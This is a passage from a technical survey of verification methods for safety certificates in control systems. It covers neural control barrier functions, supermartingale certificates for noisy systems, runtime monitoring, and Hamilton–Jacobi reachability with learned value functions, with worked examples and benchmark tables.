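The discrete-time condition is quadratic in u here, because h squares the next state. The permitted actions still form an interval in this example, but with a neural h they can form several separate regions, and the filter's problem is then no longer a quadratic program. The continuous-time condition avoids this, but it guarantees the decay rate only if the filter updates its action continuously. The running example is a straight-line approximation of the continuous plant ẋ = x + u in steps of 0.1 seconds. With α = 5, the formula above gives u = −0.37 at x = 0.9. Updating this action continuously would leave h at 0.115 or more after 0.1 seconds, but holding it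 fixed leaves h at 0.087. The state is still safe, but h has fallen faster than the condition allows, so a digital filter needs a margin for the time between updates.

### Why valid barriers are hard to find

Limited actions are the most common problem. If u must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, h = 1 − x² is no longer a control barrier function, because at x = 1 even u = −0.5 leads to 1.05. This problem would not show up in the filter at x = 0.9, where the −0.39 it needs is within the limits. One step later it needs about −0.70, which the actuator can't deliver. The system could no longer be kept safe once x passed 0.5, which is exactly where the set for h = 0.25 − x² ends, and that function remains valid under this limit.

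A verifier must therefore check whether the *best* allowed action satisfies the condition. Because the condition is linear in u, its best value over a set of actions with flat sides occurs at a corner. Li and colleagues evaluate the condition at each corner and take the maximum. The result is a function of the state alone, which α,β-CROWN can bound.

A second difficulty arises when the action affects the constrained quantity only after a delay. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at distance d with speed v, and the action u is its acceleration. The obvious barrier is h = d. But its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so no action can satisfy the condition when the car is close and fast. A standard remedy is to take the condition itself, −v ≥ −αd, as a new barrier:

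h₂ = αd − v.

This is a speed limit that falls as the car gets closer, similar to the one in the spacecraft docking benchmark. The rate of change of h₂ is −αv − u, which now includes the action u. For systems where the action takes even longer to have an effect, one repeats the step.

This construction is safe but can be very cautious. At the speed limit v = αd, the car has to brake at αv = α²d. If the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² and the wall is up to 100 metres away, α can be at most 0.22. The speed limit is then 22 m/s at 100 metres and 2.2 m/s at 10 metres, although the car could stop in time from 32 m/s and 10 m/s respectively. The barrier h = 10d − v² is better because it follows the true braking curve, but finding it requires knowledge of this particular plant. The decay rate also adds caution. In the running example at x = 0.9, the requirement h(x⁺) ≥ 0 alone allows any action up to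 0.1, while the rule with the factor 0.5 allows only actions up to −0.39.

ReLU networks bring a difficulty that smooth functions don't have, because the gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with the plant

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

and the function h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network of four neurons can represent. The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond. Wherever h has a gradient, the action affects ḣ, and with no limit on u some action satisfies the condition. Yet the diamond is not safe. At its top corner, (0, 1), x₂ rises at rate 5 whatever the action is, and the state leaves. Just to the right of the corner the condition demands an action below about −5, and just to the left it demands one above about 5. No single action does both. Random samples would almost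 surely miss this, since the points without a gradient have zero area.

### Training a barrier and checking it

Before neural barriers, engineers mostly used sum-of-squares programming to search for polynomial barriers. A neural network can represent a much wider range of sets. Training usually follows the same counterexample-guided loop as for Lyapunov functions.

The first verifiers were SMT solvers, which can take hours even on small networks. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, dReal and Z3, on barriers with one hidden layer for a plant with two state variables. Verification with dReal took 0.36 seconds for 20 neurons and 1.27 seconds for 32, but did not finish within three hours for 64. Z3 did not finish in that time even for 20.

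Solvers in this line of work usually check h together with one particular controller, which can lead them to reject a valid barrier. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a drone has to avoid a tree trunk. dReal found a state just inside the boundary, with h = 0.0033, where the original controller makes h fall at a rate of 1.30. But h would rise there without any steering, so a safe action exists. The barrier itself passed the exact check, and a filter can use it to correct the controller only where necessary.

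### Exact checks of ReLU barriers

Like Hyperlyve's check of Lyapunov functions, the exact method works through the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. In continuous time a trajectory can leave the set only through its boundary, h = 0, so Zhang and colleagues need to examine only the regions that the boundary passes through. They divide the state space into small cubes and use linear bounds to discard those in which h cannot be zero. Interval arithmetic then lists the possible combinations of active neurons in each remaining cube, and linear programs remove the combinations that never occur on the boundary. A nonlinear program then searches each region for a state without a safe action, and further programs do the same where regions meet.

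This took 2 seconds for the 64-neuron barrier on which dReal had failed, and 108 seconds for one with 1,024 neurons. The number of state variables has a much larger effect. For the drone, which has three, a barrier with two layers of 64 neurons took 3.3 hours.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, simplify the check for a loop whose controller is fixed. If h(x) = w·x + b in some region, the boundary there is safe when

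w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point in the region, where f now describes the whole closed loop. Ren and colleagues prove that the set is invariant if and only if this holds in every region that the boundary properly crosses. A point where several regions meet has to satisfy the inequality for each of them. In the diamond example, any fixed action at the top corner violates at least one, so the check catches the problem. The 2023 method must also examine combinations of regions that meet, and n regions with a common point have 2ⁿ − 1 of these.

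The algorithm finds one boundary region by repeatedly halving the line segment between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves from each region to its neighbours. Because the condition is exact, a violation proves that the certificate is invalid, whereas a failed check by the older method does not show whether the certificate is valid.

Ren and colleagues applied the algorithm to 24 trained networks on four systems and found that seven were false certificates. This rate depends on how the networks were trained, and most of the failures were among the larger networks for each system, but it shows that successful training is weak evidence of a valid certificate. The 2023 method verified five of the 24, all for the system with two state variables. On the rest, it was inconclusive or ran out of memory. The table shows some of the larger cases from both papers.

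| Method | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, action left open | 2 | 1,024 | 1.8 min | valid |
| 2023, action left open | 3 | 64, 64 | 3.3 h | valid |
| 2023, action left open | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 3.9 h | valid |
| 2025, fixed loop | 2 | 96, 96 | 13 min | false |
| 2025, fixed loop | 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 h | valid |
| 2025, fixed loop | 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 h | false |
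| 2025, fixed loop | 6 | 20 | 5.5 h | valid |
| 2025, fixed loop | 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 h | false |

The number of regions largely determines these times. In the third row, the boundary of the six-variable barrier for a spacecraft that must stay near another crosses 207,405 regions. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) therefore adds a term to the training loss that favors boundaries crossing fewer regions, which speeds up the exact check without making the barriers noticeably worse.

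### Bounding the gradient

Listing regions works only for networks made of linear pieces. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) handles smooth activations such as tanh, which gave the largest safe sets in its experiments. The continuous-time condition contains the gradient of h, but ordinary linear bound propagation bounds only h. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor for each layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound each factor between linear functions and combine these bounds with McCormick envelopes, starting from the last layer. They bound the plant's dynamics with a linear approximation and an error term, then use McCormick envelopes again to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics.

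The result is a linear lower bound on the whole condition over a small region of states. If this bound is non-negative throughout the region, or if h is negative throughout, the region passes. The opposite bounds can prove that a region contains a violation. If neither test succeeds, the method cuts the region in two. It uses triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of boxes, because the condition usually depends on several variables at once, and a box can be cut along only one variable at a time.

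On the easiest benchmark, which had two layers of 64 neurons, the new method completed the proof in 1.7 seconds, while dReal took 635. On another, the new method took 5.8 seconds and dReal took 1,820. dReal timed out on two more, including a barrier with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds. The new method ran on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Its hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and about three million regions, although the network was no larger than the one in the easiest benchmark. As in reachability analysis, the plant and the shape of the condition affect verification time more than the number of neurons does.

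### Monotone systems with thousands of variables

Every method so far becomes impractical at somewhere around ten state variables. Alavi and colleagues reach 13,659, by restricting attention to *monotone* systems. In such a system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step:

if x ≤ y and u ≤ v, then f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where the inequalities apply to each variable separately. Road traffic is often modelled this way, since more cars on one stretch never mean fewer cars on the next. The unsafe set must also be *upper-closed*, which means that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. Congestion above a threshold has this form. The running example's loop is monotone, but its unsafe set is not upper-closed, because it also contains the states below −1.

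Under these two assumptions, a safe system always has a certificate h that never increases when the state rises. The proof uses the set of all states that lie at or below some reachable state. This set is invariant because the system is monotone, and it contains no unsafe state because any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe.

With such an h, checking takes very little computation. Suppose the state space is divided into boxes, and a box has lowest corner a and highest corner b. If h(a) is negative, h is negative throughout the box, so the box needs no check. Otherwise it is enough that h(f(b)) ≥ 0, because every other state in the box has a successor no higher than f(b). One simulated step from b is therefore enough to check the whole box, and the method needs only a simulator of the plant, not its equations. With a fixed number of boxes, the number of simulator calls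 grows in proportion to the number of state variables.

The largest example is a network of oscillators connected like a large power grid. Alavi and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate for it in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulated samples. A traffic network with 1,000 variables took 542 seconds, and a model of protein production in cells, also with 1,000 variables, took almost four hours. On a population model, two earlier tools succeeded with two variables and failed with three or more, but neither tool exploits monotonicity, which made their task harder.

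Fixed-time safety is easy to check for these systems even without a certificate. When there is a highest starting state and a highest disturbance, one simulation that combines them bounds all other trajectories. The certificate removes the time limit, but this can still take a lot of work. The traffic proof is K-inductive with K = 50,000, so its induction step relies on a very long stretch of safe behaviour. With K = 1, a traffic model with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes.

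The method assumes that the system is monotone and does not test this. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their large examples are all already monotone. Many controlled machines are not monotone. For instance, a drone that tilts further to the right loses lift and sinks.

### Certificates built from parts

Large systems often consist of many similar units, such as the vehicles in a platoon. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each unit its own barrier hᵢ, which depends only on the unit and its neighbours. The barriers have to satisfy

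ḣᵢ ≥ μᵢ₁h₁ + μᵢ₂h₂ + … + μᵢqh_q,

where q is the number of units and μᵢⱼ is at least 0 whenever j differs from i, and exactly 0 when j is not a neighbour. Suppose that all the barriers start non-negative and hᵢ is the first to reach zero. Its own term on the right then vanishes and the others are not negative, so hᵢ cannot fall any further. All units therefore stay safe together. Each unit also has a Lyapunov function with a similar condition, which proves that it reaches its goal. The verifier can check one unit at a time, so no single query has to contain the whole system.

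Training and verification took 2,223 seconds for a platoon of three vehicles behind a leader. Starting from scratch took 7,207 seconds for six vehicles and did not finish for 30. Zhou and colleagues instead reuse the three-vehicle controllers and certificates for platoons of 30 and 300, which takes no extra computing time.

Their theorem for this reuse does not cover the larger platoons as written. It requires a one-to-one match between the vehicles of the new system and those of the verified one, which is impossible if the new system has more vehicles. The safety conditions involve only nearby vehicles, so they may well carry over wherever the surroundings are the same. Convergence is less certain because it also depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the coupling between all the vehicles, and these eigenvalues can change as the platoon grows.

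The proofs are also about learned models. Zhou and colleagues fit neural networks to the equations of motion, verify the conditions for those networks in discrete time, and tighten each condition by a margin to allow for the difference from the true continuous system. Part of this margin is the largest model error found on a grid of sample points, so the guarantee depends on the error being no larger between those points.

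## Certificates for systems with random disturbances

The barrier certificates described so far prove safety under every disturbance up to a known size. Wind gusts and sensor noise often have no fixed maximum size, but larger ones are less likely. A proof can then rarely rule out failure, so it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure instead.

### When noise has no bound

Add a random disturbance w to the running example, so that the closed loop becomes

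x⁺ = 0.9x + w.

Suppose w is drawn independently at each step, with mean zero and variance 0.0004 (standard deviation 0.02). If |w| never exceeds 0.1, the state stays in the interval from −1 to 1, as shown earlier with the barrier h = 1 − x².

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so from every state in the interval, a large enough w would push the state out in a single step. No bounded set is therefore invariant. Let q be the smallest probability of leaving in one step from any state in the interval. It is tiny, because from x = 0 the noise would have to reach 50 standard deviations, but it is not zero. The probability of staying inside for n steps is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero. The state therefore eventually leaves with probability 1, although almost certainly not within any time that matters in practice.

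A simple repair is to keep the worst-case proof and bound the probability that the noise exceeds the proof's limit of 0.1. Gaussian noise with this variance exceeds 0.1 in size about once in 1.7 million steps. The state can leave the interval only if this happens, so the risk over 100 steps is at most 0.006%. But this calculation requires knowing how often extreme noise occurs. If only the variance is known, the bound on the probability that |w| exceeds 0.1 is 4% per step, and summing this over 100 steps gives no useful bound.

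### A function whose expected value does not rise

A *supermartingale certificate* is a function V of the state that meets three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
3. E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) for every other state x.

Here E is the expected value, the average over all possible disturbances weighted by their probabilities. The term "supermartingale" comes from probability theory, where it means a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. One example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games.

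If such a V exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is at most V(x₀). To see why, freeze each run at the moment it becomes unsafe. By the third condition, the expected value of V after T steps is still at most V(x₀). The frozen runs contribute at least 1 each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Hence

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ E[V after T steps] ≤ V(x₀).

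The bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for all time. This is *Ville's inequality*, from 1939. It also implies that a gambler playing fair games who starts with 5 dollars and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars.

With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, no such V can give a useful bound. The state eventually leaves with probability 1, so V(x₀) must be at least 1. The usual remedy is to let the expected value rise by a small constant c per step:

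E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) + c.

After T steps the average is at most V(x₀) + cT, and the same argument gives

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ V(x₀) + cT.

*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses this form with a neural network as V and checks the conditions through relaxations of the network.

### The running example

Take V(x) = x², which is at least 1 on the unsafe states. Since w has mean zero, the cross term averages out:

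E[V(x⁺)] = 0.81x² + 0.0004 ≤ V(x) + 0.0004.

So c is 0.0004, the variance of the noise. If the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.1, then V(x₀) is at most 0.01, and the risk over 100 steps is at most

0.01 + 100 · 0.0004 = 0.05, or 5%.

The bound grows with every step and reaches 100% after 2,475 steps, when it no longer says anything.

For Gaussian noise, 5% is far too high. But the calculation used only the mean and variance, so the bound also holds for other noise with the same mean and variance, including noise with rare, large jumps. Suppose w is usually zero but jumps to 1.1 or −1.1, with equal probability, about once in 3,000 steps. Its variance is also 0.0004, and any jump from |x| ≤ 0.1 takes the state directly into the unsafe set. The true risk over 100 steps is just over 3%, so no bound based only on the mean and variance could be much lower than 5%.

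A different V can use the full Gaussian distribution. With

V(x) = exp(200(x² − 1)),

a standard formula for Gaussian averages shows that the expected value rises only near the centre, by less than 10⁻⁸⁷ per step. The resulting bound on the risk over 100 steps is below 10⁻⁸⁵. The choice of certificate can therefore matter far more than the system itself, and this is a reason to search for V among neural networks instead of a few simple formulas.

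### Reaching a goal before failing

A system that will eventually fail can still be very likely to finish its task first. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. To prove that the system reaches the goal without first becoming unsafe with probability at least p, it requires a non-negative V such that

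- V(x) ≤ 1 on the initial states,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states, and
- E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), for some fixed ε > 0.

A run can become unsafe only if V rises from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p), and Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to 1 − p. A run also cannot stay outside both the goal and the unsafe set forever, because V would decrease by ε per step on average and cannot fall below zero.

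In the running example, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1 and the initial set |x| ≤ 0.5, and take V = 4x². V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 4 on the unsafe states, so p is 0.75. Outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.006 per step on average. The loop therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 75%, for any independent noise with this mean and variance. The guarantee has no time limit, but the expected time until the loop reaches the goal or fails is at most 1/0.006, or about 167 steps.

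### Learning and checking the certificate

The older approach replaces the continuous system with a finite model that divides the state space into cells and assigns a probability to each move between them. According to Žikelić and colleagues, the approximation error accumulates at every step, so the model must be larger for longer time horizons. A certificate avoids this because its conditions concern a single step.

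Žikelić and colleagues train the controller by reinforcement learning, then continue training it jointly with a neural network V in a counterexample-guided loop. Interval arithmetic is enough to check V on the initial and unsafe sets. The expected decrease is harder to check because the average of a neural network over random noise has no simple formula.

They bound this average by dividing the possible disturbances into cells:

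E[V(x⁺)] ≤ Σ (probability of cell) · (largest V(x⁺) over the cell).

Interval arithmetic bounds the largest value in each cell. For example, if w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the average of w² is 0.0033. A single cell gives a bound of 0.01, four equal cells give 0.0063, and 20 give 0.0039. The bound is valid with any number of cells, but the number needed for a tight bound multiplies with each additional noise variable. For unbounded noise, the method first rescales each independent disturbance to a bounded range.

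This covers the noise, but the condition must also hold at infinitely many states. The verifier checks a grid such that every state is within distance τ of a grid point, and demands a margin at each point x̃:

E[V(x̃⁺)] < V(x̃) − τK.

The constant K limits how fast the difference between the two sides can change between grid points. The verifier computes K from the *Lipschitz constants* of the plant, the controller and V, which are upper limits on how steeply each function can change. A steep V requires a large margin or a very fine grid.

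The method proved success probabilities between 90% and 93% for three systems with two state variables each. When the controllers had received only brief training, Žikelić and colleagues could not find a certificate for any of them without training them further. Training each controller further along with V produced certificates for two of the three, with success probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%. These guarantees cover only the retrained controllers. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise reports that existing deep controllers often fail to achieve high reach-avoid probabilities, and trains controller and certificate jointly for systems in continuous time.

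In continuous time, the expected rate of change of V replaces its expected change per step. For one state variable with dynamics f and noise of intensity σ, this rate is

V′(x)·f(x) + ½σ²·V″(x).

The second term corresponds to the 0.0004 in the running example and arises because noise raises the average of a function that curves upward. The verifier must therefore also bound the network's second derivative. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this by interval bound propagation, and its examples include an inverted pendulum with a neural controller.

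### Why high probabilities need logarithms

For a success probability of 99.9999%, V has to climb from at most 1 on the initial states to at least a million on the unsafe ones. If the two sets are close together, V must be extremely steep, and the grid becomes too fine to check. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training a network W that represents the logarithm of V. W has to climb only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

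ln E[exp(W(x⁺))] ≤ W(x) − ε.

This condition is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the average of W, because the exponential gives large values of W more weight. But the gentler slope allows a coarser grid, which more than compensates. In one worked example with a 99.99% threshold, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so it needs about 3,600 times fewer points for two state variables.

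Badings and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer, even if the neurons that one layer amplifies most have little effect on the next. Their method weights each neuron by its influence on the output and accounts for ReLUs being partly linear. On a small example network, this lowers the bound from 10 to 4.

The table gives the highest probability that each method certified in its main experiments, which started from fully pre-trained controllers. The times are averages for the logarithmic method and exclude the controller's initial training.

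| System | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | – | 99.99% | 400 s |

In a preliminary test with four state variables, the logarithmic method certified a probability of 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs with different random seeds. The networks have just three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and Badings and colleagues identify the number of state variables as the limit on scaling.

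Reinforcement learning may offer another source of certificates, because it already estimates a *value function*, the expected total of future rewards. Suppose the controller earns a reward of 1 for each step in the goal set, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. Outside the goal there is no reward, so the value function U satisfies U(x) = γ·E[U(x⁺)]. Since γ is less than 1, the expected value of U rises wherever the goal is reachable. U cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so

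V(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(x)

is non-negative and falls on average. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, extend this idea to a wide class of specifications, but only to prove that they hold with probability 1. Their experiments use small grid worlds in which they can calculate U exactly. A neural estimate of U would still need a verifier.

### How tight the conditions are

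A system can meet its specification and still have no certificate of a particular kind. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares several sets of conditions. The most restrictive set uses one function to prove that the system stays safe forever and another to prove progress towards the goal. It cannot certify the Gaussian case above, however likely the system is to reach its goal before it fails.

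Reach-avoid supermartingales don't require permanent safety, but their proof assumes that the state never leaves the region where V is defined. Gaussian noise violates this assumption for any bounded region. One can repair the proof by also requiring V ≥ 1/(1 − p) outside the region.

A less restrictive condition uses a function h that acts as a lower bound on the probability of success. It must be at least p on the initial states, at most 1 on the goal and at most 0 on the unsafe states. Everywhere else it must satisfy

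h(x) ≤ λ·E[h(x⁺)]

for some λ between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues prove that every reach-avoid supermartingale yields a function h = 1 − (1 − p)V that satisfies a version of this condition. In the running example, h is 1 − x², the same function that served as a barrier without noise. For a single initial state and any p below the true probability of success, a suitable h always exists. Whether one function can always serve a whole set of initial states is an open question.

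The difference appeared in experiments with small networks. On a system with two state variables and a threshold of 80%, reach-avoid supermartingales with two layers of four neurons failed, while networks of the same size satisfied the condition on h. With eight neurons per layer, both succeeded. The form of the certificate mattered too. On another two-variable system, the neural search found no certificate, but convex optimisation found polynomial certificates for 15% at degree 8, 50% at degree 10 and 65% at degree 16. The certified probability can therefore depend more on the certificate than on the system. The comparison is not entirely independent, since its authors include Žikelić and Bai Xue, who had proposed the condition on h.

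### Probability bounds and statistical evidence

The probability in a certificate is taken over the random disturbances, and the proof involves no sampling. The guarantee holds for every initial state in the set, but it depends on the assumed distribution of the disturbances.

Simulation gives a statistical guarantee, which holds only at a chosen confidence level. To conclude with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million, one needs about 4.6 million independent runs without a failure. The conclusion applies only to initial states drawn in the same way and to runs of the same length. SCORE, the sampling method for Lyapunov functions, also gives results with a confidence level. So do some probabilistic shields, and their statistical errors accumulate from step to step.

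Sampling can still test whether the assumed model fits the deployed system. A single rise in V doesn't show that the certificate is invalid, because V only has to fall on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and gains whenever V rises by more than the condition allows on average. If the condition holds, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, so the money is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 units then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

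The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's action by 20%, and every version of the monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs. When they weakened it by only 5%, the condition failed at every step, but each version raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs.

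## Safety value functions: from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to learned world models

A barrier certificate proves that one set of states is safe, but it doesn't show whether a larger set is also safe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest safe set by computing a *safety value function*, which gives, for each state, how close the system must come to failure even under the best possible control.

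### The closest approach to failure

The method starts from a margin function l(x), which is negative in failure states and non-negative elsewhere. A common choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The smallest margin along a trajectory measures how close it comes to failure. The value function V(x) is the largest value of this smallest margin that any sequence of actions from x can achieve. If V(x) is negative, every sequence of actions from x leads to failure.

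The closest approach happens either now or later, so V satisfies

V(x) = min(l(x), max over u of V(x⁺)).

This is the *safety Bellman equation*. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so good behaviour later can make up for a failure. This equation instead takes a minimum over time, so the value reflects the worst moment. If there is a disturbance, the equation assumes the worst one for the action the controller has already chosen.

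The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the *largest safe set*. From each of them, the equation guarantees an action with V(x⁺) ≥ 0, so a controller can keep the system in the set. No safe set can be larger, because failure is unavoidable from any state outside this set. V is therefore also a control barrier function, and computing it is in principle a general way to construct one.

In the running example, let the action again be limited to |u| ≤ 0.5 and take l(x) = 1 − |x|. As shown earlier, if the state starts above 0.5, its distance from 0.5 grows by 10% at every step even under the strongest inward push. From x = 0.6, it becomes unsafe on the 17th step. The margin l(x) is 0.4 at the start, but failure is already unavoidable, so V is negative. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the controller can always stop the state from moving outward, so the smallest margin is the one at the start and V = 1 − |x|. The largest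 safe set therefore contains only half of the non-failure states.

A filter that checks only whether the next state is a failure would intervene too late. On the path from 0.6, it first detects a problem after 16 steps, at 0.96, when even the strongest inward push leads to 1.005. A filter based on V instead accepts an action only if V(x⁺) ≥ 0, and otherwise applies the action that makes V(x⁺) largest. For example, if the state is 0.45 and the controller proposes u = 0.3, which would lead to 0.525, the filter applies −0.5 instead and the state moves to 0.445. Engineers call such a filter *least restrictive* because it overrides the controller only when the next step would leave the safe set. It then applies the safest action, whereas the quadratic-program filter makes the smallest sufficient correction.

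One way to compute V is to start with V = l and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. After k rounds, V accounts for the next k steps, and the states it labels safe are those with

|x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5/1.1ᵏ.

This limit is 0.95 after one round, 0.69 after ten and 0.504 after 50. The computed safe set contains the true one and shrinks towards it, so stopping early labels some states as safe even though failure from them is unavoidable.

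### From grids to neural networks

In continuous time, V(x, t) is the closest approach between time t and a final time T. The equation becomes

min(∂V/∂t + H, l − V) = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

H is the largest value of ∇V·f(x, u, w) that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance w. V stays constant along the best trajectory if the closest approach is still to come, and equals l if the system is at its closest now. Solvers start at time T, when V is known, and work backwards.

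The classical solvers store V on a grid of states. With 101 points per state variable, a grid has about a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five state variables. Attempts with seven needed grids so coarse that numerical errors quickly accumulated.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state and time as inputs. Training needs no examples of the correct V, because the loss measures how badly the network violates the equation at randomly chosen points. Training starts at the final time and gradually extends backwards. The equation contains the gradient of V, which ReLU networks represent poorly, so the network uses sine activations. On a two-aircraft pursuit problem with three state variables, the computed set differed from the exact set by 0.43% of the volume.

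Training took 16 hours for that problem and 20 hours for a nine-variable problem in which a pursuer chases two vehicles. In the second problem, DeepReach found starting positions from which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. Analyzing one pair of vehicles at a time misses these positions. Bansal and Tomlin also solved a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle.

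### What the neural solvers lose

A grid solution is accurate up to numerical error, which shrinks as the grid is refined, but a trained network has errors of unknown size. If the learned V is slightly too high near the boundary, the filter treats a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable, and it intervenes too late.

The DeepReach loss penalises errors in both directions equally, so many of them fall on the dangerous side. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, measured this on a six-variable version of the aircraft pursuit, where the exact solution is known. DeepReach's value was too high at about half of the states. ConDR trains the network to err on the low side. It relies on the fact that V lies at or below the true value function if it satisfies two inequalities everywhere:

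V ≤ l and ∂V/∂t + H ≥ 0.

The form of the network guarantees the first condition. For the second, the loss enforces a margin, ∂V/∂t + H ≥ ε, so that small training errors do not violate the condition. Another term in the loss keeps the network from labelling every state unsafe. The learned value was then too high at only 0.6% of the states, and the share of unsafe states that the network labelled safe fell from 1.2% to 0.06%.

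Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the equation with the margin is never too high and is too low by at most ε times the remaining time. The trained network only approximates that solution, and it violated one of the inequalities at 1 to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25 to 52% for DeepReach. From such samples one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the violation stays below a calculated limit on 99% of the states and times. This statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof, which would need the limit to hold at every state and time.

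The table shows how often simulated vehicles collided when each learned value function served as a filter.

| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pursuit, relative position | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Aircraft pursuit, separate positions | 6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

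In the first two rows, every run started from a state that is safe according to the exact solution, so the remaining collisions are failures of the filter. In the last two rows, some collisions may have been unavoidable.

### Reinforcement learning and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning can also estimate V from simulated steps, without the equations of motion. However, the safety Bellman equation has more than one solution. If we cut off the margin l in the running example at a minimum of −1, the constant function V = −1 satisfies the equation at every state, which would make them all unsafe. The true value function is the largest solution, but nothing in the equation makes a learning algorithm converge to it.

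The usual remedy adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min(l(x), max over u of V(x⁺)).

Each update with this equation is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous value. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

That solution differs from the true V because discounting gives distant failures less weight. In the running example with γ = 0.9, the value at x = 0.6 is about +0.18, although the system fails 17 steps later whatever the controller does. The filter would accept every state up to 0.68. With γ = 0.99, the boundary is within 0.0001 of the correct 0.5, but each update is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the remaining error instead of 10%. Even an exact solution of the discounted equation can therefore label states as safe when failure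 is unavoidable. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) stresses that training on this equation does not certify safety.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) obtains a contraction without discounting. It divides time into slices and solves them one by one, starting from the last. The value in each slice is a weighted average of the next slice, which is already known, and the best neighbouring value in the same slice, capped at l. The known slice anchors the solution, as the discount did before. The exact scheme converges to the true V as the steps in time and space shrink, but the networks that represent the slices add their own errors. The experiments include a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a system with 40. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports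 benchmarks with up to 80, so an approximate V can now be computed for systems with too many dimensions for a grid.

### Verifying a learned value function

A full proof is possible if one no longer claims to have found the largest safe set. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) fix one backup controller, a classical linear design with limited actions. They then verify only that no state labelled safe is a failure and that the backup controller never leads out of this set. These are the conditions on a barrier certificate, so V need not solve the Bellman equation. A mixed-integer solver checks both conditions over the whole state space.

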